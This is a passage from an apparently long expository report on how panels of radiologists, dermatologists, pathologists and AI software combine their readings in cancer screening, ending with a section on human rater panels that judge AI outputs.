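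For three readers, this measure equals two thirds of the gap between the best and the worst, so a limit of 0.17 allows a gap of about 0.25. It doesn't depend on the middle reader's accuracy, which can matter a great deal. For example, a panel with accuracies of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.775 has the same average difference as one with accuracies of 0.90, 0.775 and 0.775. If errors are independent, a majority vote would be 5 percentage points more accurate than the best reader in the first panel, but only 1.5 points more accurate in the second.

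The limit of 0.17 is also approximate, because it is the point where a line fitted to scattered results crosses zero. The MR images allowed only 24 panels of three. Each reader of those images saw only about 31 with serious findings, so the standard error of a reader's sensitivity is as high as nine percentage points, and some of the apparent differences between readers must be due to chance.

On the X-rays, panels with more unequal members did worse relative to the best reader in specificity but not in sensitivity. On the MR images, they did worse in sensitivity but not in specificity. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid missed tumours should therefore compare its readers on sensitivity rather than on a combined score.

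Kurvers and colleagues advise pooling when nothing is known about individual readers, since a panel reliably beats the average reader. A hospital with records of readers' accuracy can use them to choose between a panel and its best reader, or to form a panel of readers with similar ability.

### The best readers can't read everything

A hospital with one outstanding reader may not have the choice, because that person's hours are limited. A screening programme has to divide all its mammograms among all its readers, so grouping the best readers together leaves the weaker ones to work together too.

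*Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2023) used nearly 3.6 million screening examinations from Sweden, England and Norway to compare random pairing with six strategies that matched readers with similar or opposite records. The researchers classified each reader as high or low on how many cancers the reader flagged per 1,000 examinations and on how many examinations the reader flagged altogether. A pair counted as flagging an examination if either member did.

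How many cancers a pair flagged clearly depended on who was in it. In England, pairs of two high-detection readers flagged more than 10.5 cancers per 1,000 examinations, while pairs of two low-detection readers flagged fewer than 7.6. But the pairing strategies hardly changed the programme's overall detection rate. Random pairing would flag 9.1 cancers per 1,000, and the six strategies would flag between 8.9 and 9.4. None of the strategies differed significantly from random pairing in any of the three countries, because the better and worse pairs balanced out.

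Choosing which radiologists to pair could still bring a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval for random pairing in England runs from 8.3 to 9.9 cancers per 1,000, which is wider than the range of detection rates across the pairing strategies. Different pairs also read different women's mammograms, and at most English centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Gommers and colleagues conclude that finding the best pairs would require data in which every radiologist reads every examination.

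Choosing members helps most when a panel needs only some of the available readers. If everyone has to take part, regrouping them may achieve little, and training the weaker readers might be more useful.

### Finding good readers without an answer key

Choosing accurate readers normally requires cases with a reference diagnosis, which can take years of follow-up to establish. Organisations often use experience or reputation instead, but these are unreliable guides. Among the family doctors studied by Blanchard and colleagues, seniority didn't reliably correlate with accuracy, and confidence did in only one of two data sets.

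In their 2019 paper, Kurvers and colleagues propose having all the readers assess the same cases, then choosing those who agree most with the others. This method needs no reference diagnoses.

The reasoning starts with one reader and one colleague who answer yes-or-no questions. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the reader's accuracy is p, the colleague's is r and their errors are independent, then

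agreement = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

Now compare two readers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, using the same colleague for both. The difference in their agreement with that colleague is

(p₂ − p₁) × (2r − 1)

If r is above one half, the second factor is positive, so the more accurate reader agrees more often with the colleague. Suppose the colleague is right 70% of the time. A reader who is right 90% of the time agrees with the colleague on 66% of cases, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees on 54%. If the colleague is right only 30% of the time, the order reverses, and the better reader agrees on 34% of cases and the worse one on 46%.

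The method averages each reader's agreement with all the others, because we may not know whether any one of them is right more than half the time. For the ranking to work, the others' average accuracy has to exceed one half. The method needs at least three readers, because two readers would always have the same agreement score and couldn't be ranked.

The proof assumes independent errors and a very large number of cases. Kurvers and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in simulations with groups of ten readers, and agreement still predicted accuracy in almost all the simulations. The exception was when there were very few cases and the correlation between readers was strongest.

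On real data, the rank correlation between readers' average agreement with others and their accuracy was 0.56 for the 101 radiologists and 0.83 for the 40 dermatologists. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the readers in the same order.) The correlation was 0.84 both for people forecasting political events and for students guessing which of two American cities was larger.

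The method may have worked less well for mammograms partly because of the factor 2r − 1 in the formula. This factor is 0.36 at the radiologists' average accuracy of about 0.68, and 0.66 at the dermatologists' average of about 0.83. The same difference in skill therefore produces a much smaller difference in agreement among the radiologists, which is harder to distinguish from chance variation.

The researchers also tested whether agreement on one set of cases predicts accuracy on another. They ranked readers by their agreement on up to 60 cases, selected the top half, quarter or twentieth, and scored them on other cases. In both medical data sets, the selected readers were more accurate than average, and 20 to 30 cases were enough to identify them reliably. Panels of three also did better under the majority rule when their members agreed more with each other.

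Twenty-five cases would be far too few to measure a radiologist's sensitivity directly, because at the mammogram test's 17% prevalence they would include about four cancers. Measuring agreement uses every case and all the other readers' answers, so it provides more information from a small set.

### When agreement is misleading

If readers are wrong more often than right on average, the method selects the worst ones. It also does not help with wicked cases, which most readers get wrong. The selected readers were better overall, but they were not the ones who could recognise a cancer that most of their colleagues missed.

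A group of readers who make the same errors can also distort the ranking. Suppose six of ten readers trained together and always give identical answers, which are right 60% of the time. The other four make independent errors and are right 80% of the time. A reader from the group of six agrees with the other nine on 80% of cases on average, while one of the better readers agrees with the others on only 60%. The method would therefore select the less accurate readers, even though average accuracy is well above one half. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that such subgroups could make the method fail but found no sign of them in their data.

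Agreement can also be a poor guide to how well a reader detects a disease when the disease is rare. In the proof, each reader has a single accuracy, but Kurvers and colleagues note that sensitivity and specificity may differ. When few women have cancer, agreement mostly reflects how readers judge healthy women. In the English screening records described earlier, the two readers agreed on 93.6% of the women. The first readers recalled 9.6%, so a second reader who recalled nobody, and therefore found no cancers, would still have agreed with them on 90.4%.

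For this reason, the shared cases should include plenty with the disease, as the test sets did. Someone has to know roughly which cases those are, so the method still needs reference diagnoses, but they needn't be exact for every case.

### Whether similar readers make similar mistakes

Choosing readers who agree with each other seems to conflict with the usual advice that groups need diversity. If the readers all miss the same cancers, their vote will miss those cancers too.

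Kurvers and colleagues reply that agreement largely results from accuracy. Two readers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of yes-or-no cases, whereas two who are right 60% of the time could agree on as few as 20%. In the data, the best readers made similar judgments, but the worst differed even from each other because readers can make mistakes on different cases. Removing readers who disagree with everyone therefore mostly removes errors.

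This answers the worry for readers of very different ability, but only partly for readers who are equally good. Three readers who are each right 80% of the time form a panel that is right 90% of the time if their errors are independent, and 80% of the time if their errors are identical. Any two of the independent readers agree on 68% of cases, while the identical readers agree on all of them, so choosing for agreement would pick the worse panel. It is probably best to use agreement only to remove the weakest readers.

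The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which adding a single AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved their results. The group improved because people and AI models tended to make different mistakes. The study used written cases, so the gain might be different for images. Cino and colleagues' neural networks, for example, failed on many of the same skin lesions as dermatologists.

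### When the patient can't choose the reader

Patients usually can't choose who reads their images, so for them it makes sense to compare a panel with whichever reader is on duty, rather than with the best reader in the building.

Suppose a clinic divides its cases equally among three readers with accuracies of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.60. A patient assigned at random has a 70% chance of a correct answer. If all three readers vote on every case, every patient has a 79% chance. The third of patients who would have had the most accurate reader lose 11 percentage points, and the other two thirds gain 19. Voting requires three times as many readings.

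Pooling also makes the result depend less on which readers a patient gets. Kurvers and colleagues (2021) report that sensitivity varied 52% less between panels of five than between single readers for breast cancer, and 54% less for skin cancer. With 27 cancers in each set, the number found differed by about three or four between two single readers and by fewer than two between two panels.

For professional fingerprint examiners, who decide whether two prints came from the same person, the reduction was 41%, from 0.17 to 0.10. Specificity and readers' thresholds also varied less in all three fields.

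Ordinary averaging would produce much of this reduction. A panel of five usually includes both strict and lenient readers, and the average of five randomly chosen values varies 55% less than a single value. Pooling also makes repeated decisions on the same case more consistent. If every reader is right 75% of the time and errors are independent, two single readers will disagree on 38% of cases, and two panels of five will disagree on 19%.

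Kurvers and colleagues compare this to equality before the law, which suffers if the verdict depends on which judge hears the case. It is similarly unfair if only one of two women with the same cancer is recalled because different radiologists were working that day. The researchers add that people tend to see a system as fairer and more trustworthy when its outcomes don't depend on who makes the decision.

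But consistency is harmful when most readers misjudge a type of case. Pooling then lowers both variation and accuracy, and the agreement between panels may give people more confidence in the wrong answer. For example, if 32% of radiologists would recognise a misleading cancer, a woman whose mammogram goes to two radiologists separately has a 54% chance that at least one will see it. If it goes to two separate panels of five that vote by majority, the chance that at least one panel will recall her is only 34%.

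## From simulated panels to clinical practice

Double reading, in which two readers assess each mammogram, is the closest screening programmes come to having five radiologists vote on every one. It is standard in Europe, while in the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Programmes have used double reading on millions of women, so their results show what pooling achieves when the answers affect patients.

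### How double reading differs from a vote

When the two readers agree, their answer normally stands. If they disagree, the case goes to a third reader, called the arbiter, or to a small group for discussion. If the arbiter knew nothing about the earlier answers, the result would be the same as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't change the outcome once two readers agree.

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) describes a Scottish service in which the arbiter has at least two years' experience and sees what both readers recorded. By contrast, a member of a simulated panel doesn't know that a case is disputed or who took which side.

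The rules also vary from place to place. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed a trial in 46 English centres, of which 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group. Some centres reviewed cases even when both readers wanted to recall the woman. The southern Dutch region covered by *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) had no tie-break, and one reader's vote was enough for a recall.

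Norway's breast screening programme uses a low quorum to flag cases and a strict consensus meeting to decide which women to recall. Two radiologists score each breast from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either sends the case to the meeting. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) report in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* that 8.9% of examinations went to a meeting and 3.2% led to a recall. The meetings therefore dismissed nearly two thirds of the cases they discussed.

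Some of those dismissals were mistakes. Hovda and colleagues ran AI software on the old mammograms and looked at the 1% it scored as most suspicious. These included 147 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next. At least one radiologist had sent 51 of them to a meeting. In 21 of those cases, the woman was recalled but further tests found nothing, so the meetings had apparently dismissed the other 30.

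### When the second reader can see the first answer

European guidelines suggest double reading with consensus or arbitration but don't specify whether the readings should be independent, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. British software lets the second reader see the first reader's opinion unless someone turns this option off.

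Cooper and colleagues compared the two arrangements among 1.12 million women. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader wanted to recall her, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when the first answer was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. If the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second reader wanted a recall in 2.3% of cases either way. Second readers seem to be swayed by seeing a colleague's answer only when that answer is to recall.

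A second reader who goes along with a recall also keeps the case from going to arbitration. Across all screenings, second readers disagreed with 38.6% of first readers' recalls when they couldn't see them and 33.0% when they could. If seeing the first reader's decision caused the whole difference, it kept about 2,200 of the 737,000 women whose second readers could see it from going to arbitration.

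After arbitration, centres recalled 4.16% of women when the second reader could see the first reader's answer and 3.96% when it was hidden, and found cancer at nearly the same rate. Hiding the answer may not explain the whole difference in recall, because first readers, who had no earlier answer to see, also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked blind. But recall rates also differed between the two arrangements within the six centres that used both, which makes a real effect more likely.

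### What a second reader adds

The best pooled estimate comes from the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019). It compares single reading with double reading followed by consensus or arbitration.

| Per 100,000 mammograms | Single reading | Double reading | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening | 460 | 497 | 1.08 (1.03–1.14) |
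| Women recalled | 6,030 | 6,512 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) |
| Unnecessary recalls | 5,540 | 5,983 | 1.08 (0.98–1.19) |
| Interval cancers | 220 | 172 | 0.78 (0.64–0.95) |

Double reading finds 8% more cancers and probably causes about 8% more recalls. That might look like two readers acting as one less cautious reader, but a lower threshold alone would achieve less. If we count the interval cancers as misses, sensitivity rises from about 68% to 74%, while the false-positive rate goes from about 5.6% to 6.0%. For a single reader who simply became readier to recall women, signal detection theory predicts a sensitivity of about 69% at the higher false-positive rate. (The rows of the table come from partly different studies, so this is a rough check.)

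Ten of the guideline's experts called the benefit of double reading small, nine called it moderate and one abstained. They noted that it helps more when the readers are less experienced. Much of the evidence comes from film mammography, which most European programmes have since replaced with digital images.

The Dutch programme used digital images and hid the first reader's answer from the second. Coolen and colleagues found that, among 99,013 examinations, the second reader raised the number of cancers detected from 616 to 698 and the number of recalls from 2,928 to 3,540. That is 13% more cancers and 21% more recalls, a larger gain with a larger increase in recalls, as we would expect when either reader can recall a woman alone. There were 6.5 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 for each cancer the first reader found.

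These comparisons take the first reader's answers from a programme where everyone knew that a second reader would follow. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read differently without a second reader. If they are more careful when working alone, the true benefit of a second reader is smaller than these comparisons suggest.

There is also a limit to how many cancers extra readers can find. Even when reviewers know where an interval cancer later appeared, they can see it on the earlier mammogram in only 20–25% of cases. Double reading in Norway had a sensitivity of 76.7%, counting interval cancers as misses. If the radiologists had found every interval cancer visible to such reviewers, sensitivity would have risen to about 81–83%.

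### From one case in six to fewer than one in a hundred

In the mammogram test set behind the simulated panels, 17% of the women had cancer. De Vries and colleagues report that screening in the north-east of Scotland found 712 cancers in 83,265 examinations, or 8.6 per 1,000. A radiologist there would have to read more than 3,100 mammograms to see as many detectable cancers as the test set had in 155.

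In the test, the simulated panels of five that found the most cancers recalled about a third of the women without cancer. No service could recall women at that rate. The Scottish service would have recalled about 27,700 women unnecessarily. It actually recalled about 2,900 unnecessarily, and roughly one in five of all the women it recalled had cancer.

A panel for routine screening would therefore need a much stricter threshold, either for each member's judgement or for the number of votes required. The screening records do confirm, on a smaller scale, that a second opinion helps.

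### How much the people and the tie-break matter

Eleven readers in the Scottish service worked in 81 different pairs (counting the same two people twice if they swapped places). The share of women recalled ranged from 1.4% to 7.9% across pairs. Arbiters recalled none of the disputed cases from some pairs and all of them from others.

Chance can produce much of that spread. One pair read only 118 examinations, so its recorded recall rate could easily fall anywhere from 1% to 8%, even if its true rate was the service's average of 4.4%. At the English rate of disagreement, that pair would send only about four cases to an arbiter. If the arbiter decided each case by coin toss, all four or none would be recalled one time in eight.

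Norway's ten centres give firmer evidence because each contributed at least 38,000 examinations. Recall rates ranged from 1.9% to 4.2%. Consensus meetings led to recall for 29% of the women discussed at one centre and 53% at another, with thousands of cases at each. This is partly because radiologists at some centres refer more harmless cases, which are then dismissed at the meeting. The women screened and the equipment also differed between centres.

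The tie-break can change the recall rate substantially even though most cases never reach it. In the English records of first screenings described earlier, both readers wanted to recall 6.0% of the women, and they disagreed about another 6.4%. An arbiter who dismissed every disputed case would leave the recall rate at 6.0%, while one who recalled them all would raise it to 12.4%.

Reading order also affects agreement. De Vries and colleagues found that pairs agreed more when the more experienced reader went first. For four of the readers, agreement with the same partners changed significantly depending on who went first. Agreement between independent readings wouldn't depend on the order, so less experienced readers were probably deferring to senior colleagues. The researchers couldn't check this directly, because the records don't show which second readers looked at the first answer.

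Pairs that agreed more didn't find noticeably fewer cancers, but the study was too small to rule out that they found fewer. A pair with a kappa of 0.8 saved work by sending 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the arbiter than a pair with a kappa of 0.4. A manager who looks only at workload could therefore think a pair is skilled when one reader is just deferring to the other.

### AI as one of the readers

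AI software can join double reading in several ways, and only some of them add an independent opinion. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies covering about a million examinations and sorted them into three designs:

- The software takes one reader's place, and a person settles any disagreement. The readings are independent if the radiologist can't see the software's answer first.
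- The software sorts the examinations, and its score determines how many radiologists read each one, if any. It directs the readers' work instead of casting a vote.
- The software marks suspicious areas while the radiologist reads. The radiologist's answer then partly reflects the software's.

Programmes that replaced a reader with AI found about as many cancers as standard reading (ratio 0.98, 95% interval 0.92–1.05), with no clear change in recalls. Using AI to sort mammograms also kept detection steady and reduced recalls by 11%. Most of the studies were simulations on old records and had the same weakness as simulated panels. When the software disagreed with a radiologist, the researchers had to use a decision that someone had made years earlier without knowing about the software.

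Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested an independent design on 15,356 women as they came for screening in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. A flag from either radiologist or the software sent the case to a consensus meeting, where the software's result was visible, but a single flag was not enough for a recall.

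| Who reads before the meeting | Cancers found | Cases discussed | Women recalled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One radiologist (average) | 88 | 887 | 494 |
| AI alone | 102 | 1,223 | 424 |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| One radiologist and AI | 110 | 1,848 | 704 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |

Two radiologists plus the software found ten more cancers than two radiologists alone, an increase of 9.5%. Adding the software also led to 861 more discussions and 149 more recalls, or about 15 recalls for each extra cancer. Replacing one radiologist with the software would have found about five more cancers than two radiologists did, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

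The software and the radiologists missed different kinds of cancer. All nine invasive cancers that only the software flagged were of a type that usually grows slowly. The software missed 13 cancers that radiologists caught, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. A panel needs members who make different errors, but the extra cancers the software found may be the ones where early detection matters least. The study also had no follow-up to reveal cancers that everyone missed, so the combined detection of 115 out of 115 is true by definition.

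A larger trial, EDITH, has just begun to test whether AI can replace one of the two people who now read each mammogram. The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) reports that recruitment started in November in Cambridge, the first of 30 planned sites, and that nearly 700,000 women will take part.

### When the AI reads first and the radiologist can see its answer

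Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied a design in which the second reading was not independent of the first. Four radiologists each acted as second reader for mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, with a first reader's marks already on the images. The marks came from AI software for a random half of the cases and from another radiologist for the rest. The second reader made the final decision.

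The odds that these second readers would overturn a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the software. Telling them who had read first raised the rate of corrections from 13.6% to 19.1%. These results are reassuring for anyone who fears that radiologists will simply accept whatever a machine suggests, but de Vries and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which wrong AI opinions swayed radiologists at every level of experience.

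Final decisions were nevertheless less accurate when the software read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%). The software flagged far more healthy breasts than the human first readers did, with a specificity of 71.5% against 84.5%, and the second readers removed only some of its false alarms. They corrected 46% of its marks on harmless specks of calcium but only 21% of those on harmless masses.

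Across both kinds of first reader, the second reader caught 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed, but dismissed 13 that the first reader had correctly marked. Because the second reading overwrote the first, those 13 correct findings were lost. An arbiter who stepped in only when two separate readings differed would have had a chance to restore them.

### The Swedish randomised trial

The strongest evidence on AI in screening comes from a design without independent readings. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram for risk. Most examinations then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. Radiologists could consult the software's marks on the more suspicious examinations. The comparison group had ordinary double reading.

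*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44.2%.

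Fewer human readings thus produced better results, which we would not expect if only the number of votes mattered. The software concentrated the second readings on the women most likely to have cancer and pointed radiologists to suspicious areas. The trial tested these two functions together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Sensitivity rose mainly because radiologists with AI found more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it. Interval cancers fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, and that fall could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The result still met the trial's goal, which was to show that AI didn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%. Most of the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 would therefore not have become interval cancers. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, when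 treatment may be harder, and others might never have harmed the woman.

### One person, one AI and a tie-breaker

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a design of the same name that keeps the readings independent and still saves work. One person and an AI system classify a case separately. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they don't, a second person decides. Every final answer therefore has the agreement of at least one person.

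Suppose each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer in three situations: the first person and the AI are both right, the first person is right and the second person overrules the AI, or the AI is right and the second person sides with it. Adding the three probabilities gives

accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

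The tree always needs one person, and needs another only when the first person and the AI disagree:

people needed = 2 − [ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)]

With h = 0.75 and a = 0.80, the accuracy is 0.6000 + 0.1125 + 0.1500 = 0.8625, and the average number of people is 2 − 0.65 = 1.35. A vote among people can save effort in the same way by calling in a third person only when the first two disagree. This vote is right with probability h² + 2h²(1 − h) ≈ 0.844 and needs an average of 3 − [h² + (1 − h)²] ≈ 2.38 people.

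| Who decides | Accuracy | People per case |
|---|---:|---:|
| One person | 0.750 | 1 |
| AI alone | 0.800 | 0 |
| Vote of up to three people | 0.844 | 2.38 |
| Confirmation tree | 0.863 | 1.35 |

Subtracting one accuracy formula from the other shows where the tree's advantage over the vote comes from:

difference = 2h(1 − h)(a − h)

The tree is more accurate than the vote whenever the AI is better than the average person. If they are equally good, the tree is as accurate as the vote and still needs fewer people.

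Improving on the AI alone is harder. The tree is a majority vote of two people and an AI, so by the rule for panels of three, it beats the AI only if the two people's odds of being right, multiplied together, exceed the AI's odds. If each person is 75% accurate, their odds are 3 to 1, so the tree beats any AI with odds below 9 to 1, or an accuracy below 90%.

Shared errors lower that limit sharply. If the two people's errors had a correlation of 0.4, and the AI's errors were still independent of theirs, the tree's accuracy would fall to 0.818, so it would beat only an AI with an accuracy below about 82%.

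Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing data sets, two of them on skin cancer. In one of these, 157 dermatologists had judged 100 dermoscopic images, 20 of them melanomas. The researchers trained a neural network on more than 58,000 other images to serve as the AI. The tree was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than votes of three dermatologists (95% interval 7.9 to 12.9). Across the six data sets, it needed 28–44% fewer human decisions than a three-person vote and was more accurate than even 15-person votes.

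In all six data sets, however, the AI alone was more accurate than the tree. In five of them, people's answers correlated more with each other than with the AI's, so two people too often agreed on a wrong answer and overruled the AI when it was correct.

Clinics may still have reasons to keep people involved. Berger and colleagues cite accountability, the law, public trust and the risk that an AI fails in unexpected ways. That last risk directly affects accuracy. The network was trained on public collections of skin images, and the test images also came largely from public sources. Its lead over the dermatologists could shrink on images from a new clinic or camera. The tree offers some protection against that, but not when the first person and the AI make the same mistake, because nobody else then looks at the case.

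Changing the AI's threshold also changes how many of the two people must say "melanoma" for the tree to reach that diagnosis. One is enough if the AI calls every lesion a melanoma, but both are needed if it never does. Settings in between allow intermediate trade-offs, and in every data set at least one setting gave both a higher true-positive rate and a lower false-positive rate than the three-person vote.

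### How AI and dermatologists compare now

Whether the tree suits a skin clinic depends on how good the AI is compared with the people there. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues reviewed 11 prospective studies of melanoma diagnosis and found almost no difference between AI and dermatologists (summarised in HealthDay, 2026). AI had a sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 75.6%, compared with 78.6% and 75.2% for dermatologists. Most of the studies used lesions that doctors already suspected of being melanoma, so the figures are weak evidence of how either performs on ordinary spots.

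Anriot and colleagues compared AI with 652 doctors on a broader set of 1,117 cases, which included rare lesions and photographs of uneven quality. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports the results. The best AI model chose the correct diagnostic category out of nine 72.2% of the time. Doctors averaged 65.9%, and those with more than ten years' experience of dermoscopy reached 74.2%. An older type of neural network was correct 56.7% of the time.

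The ranking changed when the question was only whether a lesion was malignant. The same model had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the doctors. Its specificity was 94%, which implies a sensitivity of about 70%, while the doctors' specificity and sensitivity were both about 65%. Experts had the highest sensitivity.

If a confirmation tree used two average doctors from this study and errors were independent, its sensitivity would be about 74% and its specificity about 85%. It would find slightly more cancers than the AI alone, but its false-positive rate would be 15%, compared with 6% for the AI. A vote of three such doctors would reach about 72% on both measures. Experts miss the fewest cancers, so a clinic using the tree would find more cancers if both doctors were experts.

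## What is known about human panels that judge AI outputs

People judge the reports, computer programs, images and conversations that AI systems produce, much as radiologists judge mammograms. Developers pay people to say which of two answers is better, then train models on those choices. Researchers ask professionals to grade a model's work, and safety teams ask people to label harmful replies. People who do any of these jobs are usually called raters.

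Nobody seems to have tested panels of raters as thoroughly as Wolf and colleagues tested panels of radiologists. In the dataset closest in size, 123 people all labelled the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety, but there is no equivalent of a cancer diagnosis to show which labels were right. The evidence therefore comes partly from studies of doctors who worked with AI and partly from studies of how often raters agree.

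### How many people see each output

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, describe three to five ratings per item as standard practice. The practice was already common in 2019. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) includes a survey of experiments from a language processing conference that year, and 57% of them collected three ratings per item.

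Two well-known tests of AI on professional work also used panels of three. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had three experts from the relevant occupation compare each piece of a model's work with a human professional's. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects and took the majority verdict of three evaluators on whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

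*Q-Eval-100K* (2025), a collection of ratings of AI-made images and videos, has about 12 raters per item in its test set but about three in its much bigger training set. An international standard suggests 15 raters per item, but the researchers considered that impractical for a collection that had already cost about $150,000.

Cost is the main reason to keep panels small. Human labels for training data cost orders of magnitude more per sample than labels from an AI model, according to *Human or Synthetic?* (2026). Each GDPval comparison took an expert more than an hour on average. Having three experts grade three samples of a model's work on each of 220 tasks requires 1,980 comparisons per model.

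### Pathologists voting with an AI's advice

The closest medical test of a panel that judges AI output used brain tumour images. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, asked 32 pathology professionals, from medical students to specialists, to find dividing cells in 48 images. They first worked alone, then at least three months later saw the same images rotated or flipped, with an AI system's suggestions marked on them.

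Three people hardly used the AI, so the researchers drew simulated panels from the other 29 and applied the majority rule to each cell. The reference answers came from three doctors who could also see an antibody stain that highlights dividing cells.

In the table, precision is the share of marked cells that were dividing. The last column applies the average rates to the 88 dividing cells in the images.

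| Who decides | Precision | Sensitivity | False marks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One doctor with AI | 0.824 | 0.817 | 15 |
| Three doctors with AI | 0.902 | 0.843 | 8 |
| Five doctors with AI | 0.924 | 0.850 | 6 |
| Seven doctors with AI | 0.934 | 0.851 | 5 |
| Nine doctors with AI | 0.934 | 0.850 | 5 |
| AI alone | 0.961 | 0.841 | 3 |

Pooling removed about two thirds of the false marks but found only about three more dividing cells. The gain in precision was statistically significant for panels of five or more, but the gain in sensitivity was not significant for any of these panels.

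The AI alone made fewer false marks than any panel and found almost as many dividing cells. So although voting helped the doctors use the AI better, it didn't clearly raise their performance above that of the AI alone. The doctors may still be useful as a check, because pathology software often does worse on images from a new hospital.

Gu and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong about a cell that a doctor had judged correctly without help, single doctors kept the right answer 73.5% of the time and panels of three 96.4%. When the AI was right and the first answer had been wrong, single doctors switched to the right answer 77.9% of the time and panels 85.2%.

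These two measures leave out the cells that both the AI and the people misjudged at first, which are the ones a panel is least able to correct. They also cover different cells for panels and single doctors, because a panel counts as right at first only if its majority was right.

The doctors all saw the same AI suggestions, which gave them a new reason to make the same mistakes. More of them wrongly marked a cell when the AI had marked it. But most of the AI's false marks misled fewer than half of the doctors, so a majority vote removed them. The vote would have kept any false mark that misled more than half.

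### Two panels with different answers

When no biopsy or follow-up is available, researchers often treat a panel's majority vote as the right answer. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested how much that answer depends on which radiologists vote. Two separate panels, each with three radiologists per image, read nearly 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings.

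The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for answers with no reliability and 1 for perfect agreement. Under the "any reader" rule, a finding counts as present if at least one of the three radiologists reports it. The last column shows agreement after the members of each panel had discussed their disagreements anonymously online.

| Finding | Two single readers | Two majority votes | Any reader | After discussion |
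|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Opacity in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lung) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

On every finding, the panels' majority votes agreed with each other more than single readers did. For oedema and nodules, though, the answer key would still have depended heavily on which three radiologists made it. The percentage of images they agreed on doesn't show this, because most images had no such finding, so the panels agreed on more than 70% of images even where alpha was about 0.3.

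The findings differ because the radiologists disagreed for different reasons. When they disagreed about a fracture, it was mostly because some of them had overlooked it, and they usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. That is why the "any reader" rule worked so well. With oedema, they saw the same faint markings but drew the line between normal and abnormal in different places. More votes would show where most radiologists draw that line, but not whether it is the right place.

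Raters can disagree about AI outputs in both ways. A wrong total in a spreadsheet is like a fracture, because anyone who is shown it can check it. Whether a chatbot's reply is too blunt is more a matter of judgment, as with mild oedema.

Duggan and colleagues had no other scans to confirm the findings, so even high agreement wouldn't have proved the panels right, since two panels could have made the same mistake.

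### Is there a right answer?

Whether a patient has cancer doesn't depend on what the readers say. The nearest equivalent for AI outputs is a narrow question of fact. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, human raters judged whether the work met specific factual, numerical and structural requirements. Pairs of raters agreed 99.8% of the time. About 30% of the verdicts were fails, so the raters weren't agreeing simply by passing everything.

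On the same measure, GDPval's experts agreed only 71% of the time. They judged which of two pieces of work was better overall, weighing style, format and relevance as well as correctness, so two experts can disagree without either making a mistake.

Experienced graders can still disagree. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people with business school grading experience scored open-ended answers but didn't settle on a single score. The researchers note that graders can differ over what is acceptable and how much partial credit to give.

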